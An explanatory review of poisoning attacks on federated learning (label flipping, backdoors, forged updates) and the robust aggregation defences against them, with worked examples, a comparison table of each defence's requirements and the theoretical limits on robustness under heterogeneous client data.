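# Defences against poisoned client data in federated learning: the evidence that they work and the questions still open

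## How federated training works and how client data can be tampered with

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on the data of many parties while each party keeps its data to itself. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph could improve a keyboard or a photo app, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre. In the paper's scheme, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in the "Hey Siri" voice feature. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) also lists proposed uses in medicine, reinsurance and drug discovery.

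The privacy makes training somewhat less secure, because nobody at the centre can look at the data a phone or a hospital trains on and notice that someone has tampered with it.

### One round of training

Clients are the devices or organisations that hold the data, and the server is the party that coordinates them. In each round of training, the server picks some clients, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its own examples, adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error on those examples, and repeats this with the next batch. After a set number of passes through its data, the client sends its result to the server. The server combines the clients' results using a formula called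 the aggregation rule, updates the shared model and starts the next round. For a typical phone application, Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days.

The standard aggregation rule is the weighted average of McMahan and colleagues, known as FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ is client $k$'s copy after local training. The difference between them, $\Delta_k$, is the client's update. The client trained on $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total for all clients in the round. The original paper averages the trained copies instead of the updates, which gives the same result because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one. A client with ten times as many examples as another therefore has ten times the influence,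 whether or not the examples are genuine.

In ordinary training, the operator holds all the data and can search it for wrong labels and oddities. Avent and colleagues point out that such cleaning methods need the clients' data, or at least data that resembles it, so they do not carry over directly to federated training. Sending the data to the server for checking would defeat the purpose of training this way. The server can examine only the clients' updates, which are large. Even the small digit-recognition networks in the original FedAvg experiments had between about 200,000 and 1.7 million parameters. Some systems also hide the individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only their sum.

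### Phones and institutions

The term federated learning covers two different arrangements. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or similar devices. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put their number at up to millions, while Avent and colleagues allow for ten billion. The server cannot normally address a particular device. The devices it selects in each round are mostly new, and 5% or more of them are likely to drop out before they finish. In cross-silo training, the clients are between two and a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals. They are identifiable, almost always available, and able to take part in every round.

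This changes what an attacker can achieve and what a defender can do about it. One tampered hospital among ten of equal size carries a tenth of the weight in every round, while one tampered phone among 5,000 carries 0.02% and probably takes part only once. A server that can identify its clients can also record how each has behaved, but a defence that relies on such records has little information to use when the clients are anonymous phones that take part only once.

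### Tampered data and forged updates

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data, but the client still runs the correct software and reports the resulting update unaltered. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training or the update.

A model with a single parameter shows the difference between tampering with a client's data and controlling the update it sends. Suppose that ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and that nine of them train on good data and send +1.0. The tenth follows the training procedure on tampered data, which happens to push the parameter the other way, and sends −1.0. The average is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If the tenth client can instead send any number, it can send −19. The average is then (9 − 19)/10 = −1.0, so one client in ten has reversed the direction of the update.

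In a real network, too, honest training limits what bad data can do. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, illustrate this with the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no data can produce a gradient of 50, but an attacker who writes the update directly can put 50 there. The same limit can make data poisoning harder to spot, since −19 stands out by its size among nine values of +1.0 and −1.0 does not. This effect has limits, because Shejwalkar and colleagues also observed that a client's update gets larger as more of its labels are wrong.

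Every poisoned dataset leads to some update, so data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, and a defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against poisoned data. Avent and colleagues draw this conclusion but wonder whether a defence built only for poisoned data might work better against it. They also leave open how closely an attacker could match the effects of a forged update by poisoning data alone.

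Published work does not always separate attacks that only tamper with data from those that need more control over the client. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences and reported seven of the attacks as data poisoning. By their own classification, only two of the seven tamper with data alone. The other five are hybrids, in which the attacker also interferes with the client's training or enlarges its update. Both require control of the client's software. An average over all seven is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can only tamper with the data.

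### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the model to perform worse overall. The damage can be small enough to go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a provider whose model reaches about 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%. With nothing to compare it against, the provider assumes that 80% is the best available. Other attackers want the model to make a particular mistake but otherwise work normally.

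Label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels but leaves the inputs alone, can serve either aim. In an example from *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), each tampered client relabels its airplane photographs as birds, and ordinary training then teaches the model to confuse the two. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or change the software. An attacker who wants general damage can flip the labels of every class.

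A backdoor is a fault that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark, called a trigger, to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model still recognises ordinary green cars but classifies those with the mark as birds. Other backdoors use a feature that occurs naturally, so the attacker might teach the model to classify all green cars as birds.

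Researchers disagree about how much the attacker knows. Avent and colleagues note that the server sends the model to every participant, so researchers often assume the attacker can read it. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this assumption is wrong for data poisoning on phones. They argue that reading the model requires breaking into the device, and that querying the copy the phone uses for everyday predictions reveals nothing useful because a different copy is being trained. In their account, the attacker cannot see the model and tampers with the data once, before training begins, but does know the server's aggregation rule. Knowing the rule is important because it allows an adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence it has to get past.

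An attacker's power depends mainly on how many clients they control, whether those clients can coordinate, and how often they take part. Most mathematical work avoids these details by assuming Byzantine clients, which can send anything. That assumption is safe for a proof, but it gives an attacker far more power than tampering with data would.

### Honest clients who differ

Honest clients send different updates because their data differs, which makes the average harder to defend. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and McMahan and colleagues treated this variation as a defining feature of federated learning, in which no single user's data represents the whole population. Researchers call this heterogeneity, or non-IID data (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed"). It causes problems even without an attack, and it makes attacks harder to detect because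 an unusual update may come from a tampered client or from an honest one with unusual data. This ambiguity also makes it harder for robust aggregation rules to do what they are meant to do, which is to keep a minority of bad updates from moving the result far.

Few researchers have access to large numbers of phones, so they divide a public dataset unevenly among simulated clients. They usually draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. One client's examples might be 60% cats, 30% trucks and a little of everything else. A single number, α, controls the skew. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, explain that with a very large α all clients have the same mix, and as α approaches zero each client has examples of only one class. They divided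 the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, plain FedAvg reached an accuracy of 30.1% with no attacker present. A modified server step that carries over momentum from earlier rounds raised this to 76.9%.

Many experiments use α = 0.5, including those by Zhang and colleagues and those in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), where the value represents severe heterogeneity. But papers define α differently, so two that report 0.5 may have tested quite different degrees of skew. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so each of ten equally common classes gets a tenth of it, whereas *Rethinking LoRA* gives every class the full α. With ten such classes and α = 0.5, a class's share of a client's data has a mean of 10% under both conventions, but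 its standard deviation is about 24 percentage points under the first and about 12 under the second.

Another limitation of this kind of Dirichlet split is that it varies how often each class appears at a client but leaves the images within a class similar across clients. Real clients also differ in their cameras, their handwriting and how carefully they label data, and Zhang and colleagues regard this kind of skew as underexplored in work on defences.

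### How researchers measure the damage

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. It is a suitable measure for attacks meant to do general harm, but it may barely fall under attacks with a narrower aim. Tolpegin and colleagues had 40% of their clients relabel dogs as cats. The finished model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test pictures, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

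The usual measure of an attack with a particular aim is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. This rate should be compared with how often the model makes the same error without an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues' untampered model already classified 200 of the 1,000 dog images in the test set as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 airplane images as birds. A success rate of 20% would therefore equal the untampered error rate for dogs but be more than 12 times the rate for airplanes.

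The size of an attack depends on the share of clients that hold tampered data and the share of samples tampered with at each of them. If all clients hold the same amount of data and a tenth of them have half their samples poisoned, 5% of all the training data is poisoned. A result that gives only one of these shares is hard to compare with others. *Decoding FL Defenses*, an audit of 50 papers on defences, describes 20% malicious clients as a common benchmark. Shejwalkar and colleagues think that is far more than anyone could control in a large network of phones.

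### What different kinds of evidence can show

Only a mathematical proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it applies to every attack its assumptions allow. But it guarantees nothing when those assumptions fail. Avent and colleagues warn that real learning problems often violate them, and cite work by Fang and colleagues in which several rules with such guarantees did little against forged updates.

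A certificate is a proof that the prediction for a particular input will not change as long as the attack stays within a stated limit, such as a maximum number of tampered clients. The proof doesn't apply beyond that limit. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the attack can't change it.

Experiments supply the numbers that proofs usually lack. A single successful attack can refute a claim that a defence is robust, but confirming such a claim is much harder. A defence that stopped five attacks did so only on the datasets and with the shares of tampered clients that were tested, and a sixth attack designed to evade it may succeed. Nearly all of these experiments are simulations, and Avent and colleagues ask researchers to state which features of the real setting a simulation captures and which it leaves out.

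An auditor who re-examines the experiments behind a defence can show that a test was too easy, for example because the dataset was hard to damage even without a defence. That removes a reason to believe the defence works, but someone has to run a harder test to show that it fails. *Decoding FL Defenses* reports harder tests of three defences.

Deployed systems have real clients, real data and, in principle, real attackers, which no simulation can offer. But an absence of known incidents is hard to interpret, because the defence may have worked, nobody may have tried to poison the model, or an attacker may have lowered its accuracy by a few points without the operator noticing.

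## How the defences decide which updates to trust

A server that cannot see the clients' data has to judge each client by the update it sends. Some defences discard suspicious updates, some give them less weight, and some change them before averaging. Their standard for a good update can come from the other clients, a fixed limit on size, clean data on the server or earlier rounds.

A small example can illustrate most of the defences. Five clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. They send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −3.0, and the last client's data has been tampered with. The ordinary average is 0.26. Without the last client it would be 1.075, so the tampering shrinks the step by about three quarters.

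### Middle values

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. Under the coordinate-wise median, the server lines up the clients' values for a parameter and takes the middle one. Under the trimmed mean, it removes a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{i \in U_j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

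Here $\Delta_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s value for parameter $j$, $n$ is the number of clients, and $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values remain after trimming. In the example, the median is 1.0. Trimming one value from each end removes −3.0 and the honest 1.3, and the remaining three values average 1.0.

The operator must choose a β at least as large as the share of attackers. Suppose the client that sent 0.9 has also been tampered with and now sends −3.0. Trimming one value off each end then leaves −3.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average −0.3, while the median is still 1.0. But Yin and colleagues note that setting β too high weakens the guarantee. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lists the trimmed mean as needing no limit on the number of attackers, but that holds only if the operator has already chosen a suitable β.

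The analyses of the median and the trimmed mean both assume that all clients hold equal amounts of data drawn from the same distribution. The median tolerates more irregular gradients, while the trimmed mean makes better use of clients with few examples each. Both take little compute. The work for the median grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters, and the trimmed mean also requires sorting.

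Defences that treat each parameter separately can discard useful updates from honest clients when those clients' data differ. For example, three honest clients might send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for a three-parameter model because each has data that bears on a different parameter. The median of every parameter is 0, so the median update leaves the model unchanged.

### The update with the closest neighbours

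Krum selects one client's update and returns it unchanged. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it after proving that a single attacker who can send any update can control any weighted average. Their first idea was to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, but two cooperating attackers can defeat that rule. If a sixth client joins the example and the two attackers send −30 and −5.14, the average of all six values is exactly −5.14. The server would then pick −5.14, because the value nearest the average has the smallest total squared distance to the rest.

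Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. If the operator assumes $f$ attackers, the server gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The server then applies the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one assumed attacker, each score covers two neighbours. The scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −3.0 are 0.05, 0.02, 0.05, 0.13 and 31.21, so the server picks 1.0.

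The rule requires $2f+2 < n$, so each score always includes more neighbours than there are attackers. Attackers therefore can't get a low score merely by staying close to each other. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient and not too noisy. Most of the computation goes into the distances, because the server has to compare every pair of clients. For 5,000 phones, that is about 12.5 million comparisons per round, each across all the model's parameters.

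Later theoretical work often uses a slightly different version of Krum. The one in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) leaves the $f$ most distant updates out of each score, instead of $f+1$, and works whenever attackers are fewer than half. In the example, this adds a third neighbour to each score, and Krum chooses 1.1 instead of 1.0. Results reported for "Krum" in two papers may therefore come from different rules.

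Krum uses only one client's update and discards the work of all the others. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=4$, it gives 1.075 in the example, which equals the honest average. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because it performs better, and they present the first proof that it is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already analysed a close variant under a different definition of robustness.

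Bulyan, another extension, uses Krum to select a set of updates. For each parameter, it then averages the selected values closest to their median. It needs at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so it can't handle even one attacker among five clients.

All these versions need a value for $f$, the number of Byzantine clients, which an operator rarely knows. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum when $f$ is estimated.

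### The geometric median

The geometric median extends the idea of a middle value to whole updates. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' models:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

where $w_k$ is client $k$'s trained model and $\alpha_k$ is its weight, normally its share of the data. The ordinary average minimises the squared distances, which is why one remote value pulls it so far. With a single parameter and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.0 in the example. With more parameters the two differ. For the three clients that each moved a different parameter, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average, so all three contributions survive.

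No formula gives the geometric median directly, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) approaches it in steps, using a method called RFA (Robust Federated Aggregation). The server starts from an estimate, weights each client's update by the inverse of its distance from that estimate, and takes the weighted average as the next estimate. In the example, starting from 0.26, the successive estimates are 0.82, 0.95 and 0.97. By the third step, the weight given to the −3.0 update has fallen from 20% to about 0.5%. *FedSECA* (2024) also allows RFA three steps in its comparison.

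Each step of RFA is a weighted average, so the server can compute it under secure aggregation. According to Pillutla and colleagues, RFA needs three times the communication of plain averaging. It needs no estimate of the number of attackers and tolerates corrupted clients as long as they hold less than half of the total weight. Weights are normally proportional to the amount of data each client holds, so one client with a very large dataset could exceed that limit alone.

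The method requires every client to carry out the averaging steps faithfully, which rules out Byzantine clients. Clients with poisoned data can still meet this requirement, and Pillutla and colleagues explicitly allow for data that an attacker changes before training or between rounds.

### Limits on size

Norm clipping shrinks every update that is longer than a limit $M$ and then averages as usual:

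$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\right)}$$

With $M=1$, the five values become 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and −1.0. Their average is 0.58, which is better than 0.26 but still well short of 1.075. Clipping limits how far any one client can pull the model. It doesn't try to find the attacker, and it also shortens honest updates.

Norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a threshold $M$, is suited to stopping attackers who enlarge their updates. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested it against attackers of this kind, who could alter their updates directly. Poisoned data often produces an update of ordinary length, which clipping leaves unchanged unless $M$ is so low that honest updates shrink too.

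Sun and colleagues also added a little random noise to every parameter after clipping. This combination comes from differential privacy, a method that uses noise to hide any one person's contribution, but they used less noise than privacy would require. They give no rule for choosing the limit or the amount of noise. In their experiment, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, and they tried limits of 3, 5 and 10. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that clipping and noise settings strict enough to stop its backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its ordinary task.

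Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the length of an individual update. Clients could clip their own updates instead, which would be enough against pure data poisoning because the attacker hasn't changed the software that does the clipping. If a client might not clip as instructed, the server needs a cryptographic proof of the update's length. Sun and colleagues describe making such proofs efficient as an open research problem.

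Centred clipping, a variant described by Zhang and colleagues, limits each update's distance from the previous round's aggregate instead of its distance from zero. If the previous aggregate was 1.0 and the limit is 1, the update of −3.0 counts as 0.0 and the result is 0.86. The method works well only if the previous aggregate was sound.

### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose that nobody tampered with anything and the −3.0 came from a hospital whose patients have a disease the other four never see. The server receives the same five numbers, so every rule above returns the same result as before, but the correct average is now 0.26. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are each wrong by 0.74, and the error recurs in every round in which the hospital's data moves its update in the opposite direction to the majority. The model may never learn to recognise the rare disease, which could be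 the main reason for including that hospital.

No formula can fix this using these five numbers alone, because it would have to give two different answers for the same input. This is the central difficulty for every method that looks for outliers.

Bucketing, which the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes, makes honest clients look more alike by shuffling the updates into small groups and averaging each group. A rule such as Krum is then applied to the averages. However, one attacker now contaminates a whole group. With 100 clients, Krum can allow for up to 48 attackers without bucketing, but only 23 with groups of two.

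### A clean dataset on the server

In FLTrust, the server holds a small dataset that it knows to be clean and trains on it in every round. This gives it an update of its own, $g_0$, to compare with each client's update $g_i$:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

The cosine is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The trust score $S_i$ is therefore zero for any client whose update points against the server's, and the formula rescales every other client's update to the length of the server's. If the server's update is 1.0, the four agreeing clients each score 1, the client that sent −3.0 scores 0, and the result is 1.0. The result would be the same if four of the five clients had sent −3.0, so the defence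 does not need an honest majority.

The honest hospital with rare patients still gets a score of zero unless the server's dataset contains such patients. FLTrust therefore depends on how representative that dataset is, and an operator who could collect fully representative data would have less need for federated learning. In principle, FLTrust can also miss narrow tampering. A client that relabels one class in ten trains correctly on the other nine, so its update can still point in largely the same direction as the server's and keep a high score.

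A server with a clean dataset can also test updates more directly. In loss-based rejection, which *Decoding FL Defenses* describes, the server measures the model's error with and without each update and removes the updates that increase the error. This test, too, covers only the kinds of example that the server has.

### Clients that resemble each other

FoolsGold treats clients as suspicious when their updates are too similar, rather than when they are outliers, as is usual. It targets an attacker who runs many clients with the same aim, and assumes that those clients behave alike while honest clients have varied data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients, using the parameters that feed the model's final output. It gives less weight to clients that closely match another,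 and a correction step protects honest clients that happen to resemble others.

FoolsGold fails badly in the five-client example. With only one parameter, all positive updates have the same direction, so the rule treats the four honest clients as copies and gives most of the weight to −3.0. Real updates have many more ways to differ, but the assumption can still fail. Honest clients with similar data can look like coordinated attackers, and a lone attacker can escape detection because no other client sends a similar update. The honest hospital, however, keeps its influence. Zhang and colleagues list FoolsGold as tolerating attackers only if they make up less than half of the clients, although nothing in their description of the rule depends on an honest majority.

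*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also treats redundancy as the warning sign. It targets label flipping by attackers who may outnumber the honest clients. The server writes each client's model as a row of numbers and uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, to find rows that are combinations of other rows. It drops these and averages the rest, on the argument that a model that can be reproduced from the others adds no information and may be an attacker's copy.

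This reasoning has two gaps. First, when two models duplicate each other, the algebra doesn't show which one has been tampered with. With a single parameter, any non-zero number can be scaled to match all the others, so FedLAD would keep only one of the five updates, and it might be −3.0. Second, the rule as stated would drop almost no clients when models are large, because a hundred separately trained models with a million parameters each will almost never be exact combinations of one another. Xiong and colleagues report low attack success with 20% to 80% malicious clients, but their mathematical argument does not explain why.

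### Clusters

Other defences sort the updates into groups and try to work out which group comes from honest clients. FLAME groups them by direction and keeps the main group. It then clips those updates to the median length of all the updates, including the ones it dropped, averages them, and adds noise in proportion to that length. In the example, FLAME drops −3.0 and clips 1.3 to the median length of 1.1, which gives an average of 1.025 before noise.

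DeepSight is designed to infer what kind of data produced an update. It measures how strongly training changed each of the network's outputs, and it compares the clients' update directions and their models' predictions. Training on a narrow set of poisoned examples tends to change few outputs strongly, whereas training on varied data changes more of them. The server marks clients with too few strong changes and removes clusters of similar clients that contain many marked ones. However, an honest client whose examples nearly all belong to one class also tends to change few outputs strongly.

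LFighter applies a narrower test for label flipping. If some clients relabel dogs as cats, their updates should differ from the others mainly in the output parameters for dogs and cats. The server finds the pair of classes where the updates differ most, splits the clients into two clusters using only those parameters, and drops one cluster based on the clusters' size and tightness. This removes much of the irrelevant variation between honest clients, but it relies on the attack being concentrated in a few classes.

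In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses in clustering. A method that always makes two clusters will discard honest clients in a round with no attack, and a method that keeps the largest cluster fails when attackers form it. In EnCAgg, the server knows that a few clients, at least two, are honest. It reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most and uses the distances between the known honest clients to decide how close updates must be to count as neighbours. It then uses those clients to identify which cluster to keep, and also keeps isolated updates that might be honest.

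The new mechanism handles those isolated updates with a small generator model, which produces artificial points along the edge of the honest cluster. The server then runs the clustering again with these points included. An honest update just outside the cluster can now join it through a chain of artificial points, while more distant updates remain outside. The server excludes the artificial points from the average.

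EnCAgg therefore recovers honest clients that are slightly unusual, but probably not the hospital at −3.0. It depends on the gap between malicious and honest updates usually being larger than the differences among honest ones, which fails when honest clients have rare data. The method also targets forged updates, not poisoned data. A group of hospitals might be able to vouch for two members, but an operator of anonymous phones would find it much harder.

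### Signs and earlier rounds

A defence can also count clients' votes on which direction each parameter should move. In Robust Learning Rate, which targets backdoors, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates to each parameter. If the absolute value of the total is below a threshold, too few clients agree on a direction, and the server moves the parameter the opposite way from the average update. The idea is that a small group planting a backdoor will push some parameters that other clients have no common reason to move.

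In the example there are four positive votes and one negative, for a total of 3. If the threshold is 3, the server applies the average of 0.26, which the −3.0 still fully distorts. If the threshold is 4, it applies −0.26 and the model moves backwards. The rule thus depends heavily on the threshold and gives no protection against a large value in an otherwise clear vote. Disagreement among honest clients can also trigger the reversal. SignGuard instead uses signs to group clients. According to Zhang and colleagues, it first removes updates that are unusually long or short, then groups clients by the mix of positive and negative signs in a random sample of parameters and averages the largest group.

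FLDetector compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones. The server predicts a client's next update from its previous one and from how the shared model has changed since, using an estimate of how gradients respond to such changes. Clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions get a high suspicion score, and the server removes them. The honest hospital should pass this check because its updates, though unusual, are consistent.

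Defences that judge a client by how consistent its updates are over time can miss many poisoned clients. A client that trains correctly on data tampered with once, before training began, sends updates about as predictable as those of an honest client with the same amount of data. The method is better at detecting forged updates, especially when the attacker changes them from round to round. It also needs clients that take part often enough to build up a history, which phones in a very large network usually don't.

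### Repair after training

P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, count a system as robust if it can recover from an attack it could not prevent. The obvious way to recover is to remove the attackers and train again, which requires every remaining client to repeat all its work.

FedRecover reduces that burden. During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update from every round. Once it knows which clients were malicious, it replays training without them and estimates most of the honest updates from the stored ones, asking clients for fresh updates only occasionally. For a model with 1.7 million four-byte parameters, storing the updates from 100 clients over 1,000 rounds takes about 680 gigabytes.

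FedRecover can't start until somebody has identified the attackers. Tracing methods try to identify them by starting with an input that the finished model got wrong and searching the stored updates for clients that pushed the model towards that error. These methods can't trace a backdoor until it causes a visible mistake, and they may also flag an honest client whose unusual data pushed the model towards the same error.

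### What each defence requires

The table lists what the server needs to run each defence. The last column gives the largest share of attackers for which the rule is meant to work, though accuracy may fall before that point. The limits for Bulyan, clipping, FoolsGold, FLAME, DeepSight and SignGuard are those listed by Zhang and colleagues. "Not fixed" means the rule sets no particular share.

| Defence | Number of attackers | Clean data or trusted clients | Sight of individual updates | Records of earlier rounds | Largest share of attackers |
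|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | No | No | Yes | No | Under half |
| Trimmed mean | Upper limit | No | Yes | No | β, which is under half |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2f + 2 < n |
| Bulyan | Yes | No | Yes | No | 4f + 3 ≤ n |
| Geometric median (RFA) | No | No | No | No | Under half of total weight |
| Norm clipping | No | No | Not if clients clip honestly | No | Under half |
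| Centred clipping | No | No | Yes | Previous aggregate | Under half |
| FLTrust | No | Clean dataset | Yes | No | Not fixed |
| FoolsGold | No | No | Yes | Each client's updates | Under half |
| FedLAD | No | No | Yes | No | Not fixed |
| FLAME | No | No | Yes | No | Under half |
| DeepSight | No | No | Yes | Yes | Under half |
| LFighter | No | No | Yes | No | Not fixed |
| EnCAgg | No | At least two honest clients | Yes | No | Not fixed |
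| Robust Learning Rate | Rough estimate, to set the threshold | No | No, sums of values and signs are enough | No | Depends on the threshold |
| SignGuard | No | No | Yes | No | Under half |
| FLDetector | No | No | Yes | Each client's updates | Not fixed |
| FedRecover | Their identities | No | Yes | All models and updates | Not fixed |

Secure aggregation rules out most of these defences in their ordinary form. The exceptions are RFA, which was designed to work with it, clipping, if the server can rely on clients to clip their own updates, and Robust Learning Rate, which needs only totals. A few hospitals that know each other could meet almost any other requirement in the table, but wrongly excluding one of them would be a serious loss.

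## What the proofs guarantee and what they rule out

A limit such as "under half" gives only the number of attackers a rule can tolerate, not how good the model will be when that many take part. To analyse model quality, theorists first bound how far the aggregate can be from the honest clients' average in one round, then work out how errors of that size affect training over many rounds.

### A bounded error in every round

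*Fixing by Mixing* defines robustness with a single number, κ. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the group's average. The right-hand side is κ times the group's variance, so the rule may miss by more when honest clients disagree more. The inequality must hold for every group of that size because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one.

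When the five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −3.0, a server that uses the median gets 1.0. If the −3.0 comes from tampered data, the honest average is 1.075 and the median is off by 0.075. If the −3.0 comes from the hospital with rare patients and the 1.3 comes from tampered data, the honest average is 0 and the median is off by 1.0. The second error is 13 times as large, but the honest clients also differ far more from one another, and the definition holds with κ = 1/3 in both cases. A rule can therefore satisfy the definition while ignoring the hospital's update.

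No rule can have a κ below $f/(n-2f)$. With $n = 100$ clients and $f = 10$ attackers, that lower bound is 0.125. Leaving out constant factors, the trimmed mean has a κ of 0.14, close to the bound, while Krum has 1.1 and both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median have 1.3. With a single attacker, the bound drops to 0.01 and the trimmed mean's κ drops with it, but Krum and the medians stay at about 1, so their guarantees hardly improve when there are fewer attackers.

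The second step turns κ into a statement about the finished model. If every honest client sends the gradient of its error over all its data in each round, then after $T$ rounds

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the honest clients' average error, $\theta_0$ the initial model, $\hat\theta$ the model that training returns, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible error. $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, and $G^2$ limits the variance of the honest clients' gradients. A gradient of zero means that, to first order, no small change to the model would reduce the error. The second term shrinks as training goes on but the first does not, so training ends near a point where the gradient is zero, though not necessarily at one.

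This doesn't guarantee the best model, because a neural network's error can be flat at worse models too. A small gradient of the average error also doesn't rule out a backdoor, which may barely affect the model's error on the honest clients' examples. The theorem covers clients that send one gradient per round, whereas FedAvg clients take many training steps before they report. *Fixing by Mixing* extends the result to clients that compute gradients on small batches and send a running average of them, known as momentum. The lasting error is again proportional to κG², but the bound holds only on average over the random batches. The result still assumes that all clients take part in every round, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones.

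### Why more training does not help

Suppose that ten clients with equal amounts of data fit a single number. Nine clients' data fits 0 best, and the tenth's fits 10 best. If someone has tampered with the tenth client's data, the right answer is 0. If the tenth client is honest and one of the other nine holds tampered data, the right answer is the average over the honest clients, 10/9 or about 1.11. The server receives the same updates in every round in both cases, so whatever number it settles on will be wrong by at least 5/9, or about 0.56, in one of them.

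Moving the unusual client from 10 to 20 doubles this unavoidable error. If the ten clients include two unusual clients and two possible attackers, instead of one of each, the error rises to 1.25. It grows with heterogeneity and with the share of attackers, and collecting more updates of the same kind cannot reduce it.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a general lower bound in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Let δ be the share of attackers and ζ² a limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients. For any training algorithm, there is a set of honest clients within that limit for which the squared gradient stays at least on the order of δζ², however long the algorithm runs. *Fixing by Mixing* writes this bound as $(f/n)G^2$. Its upper bound of 4κG² matches the lower bound up to a constant factor for any rule whose κ is proportional to $f/n$.

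The attacker in the ten-client example trains correctly on data that an honest client might have held. The limit therefore applies to poisoned data as well as to forged updates, and a defence designed specifically for poisoned data is also subject to it.

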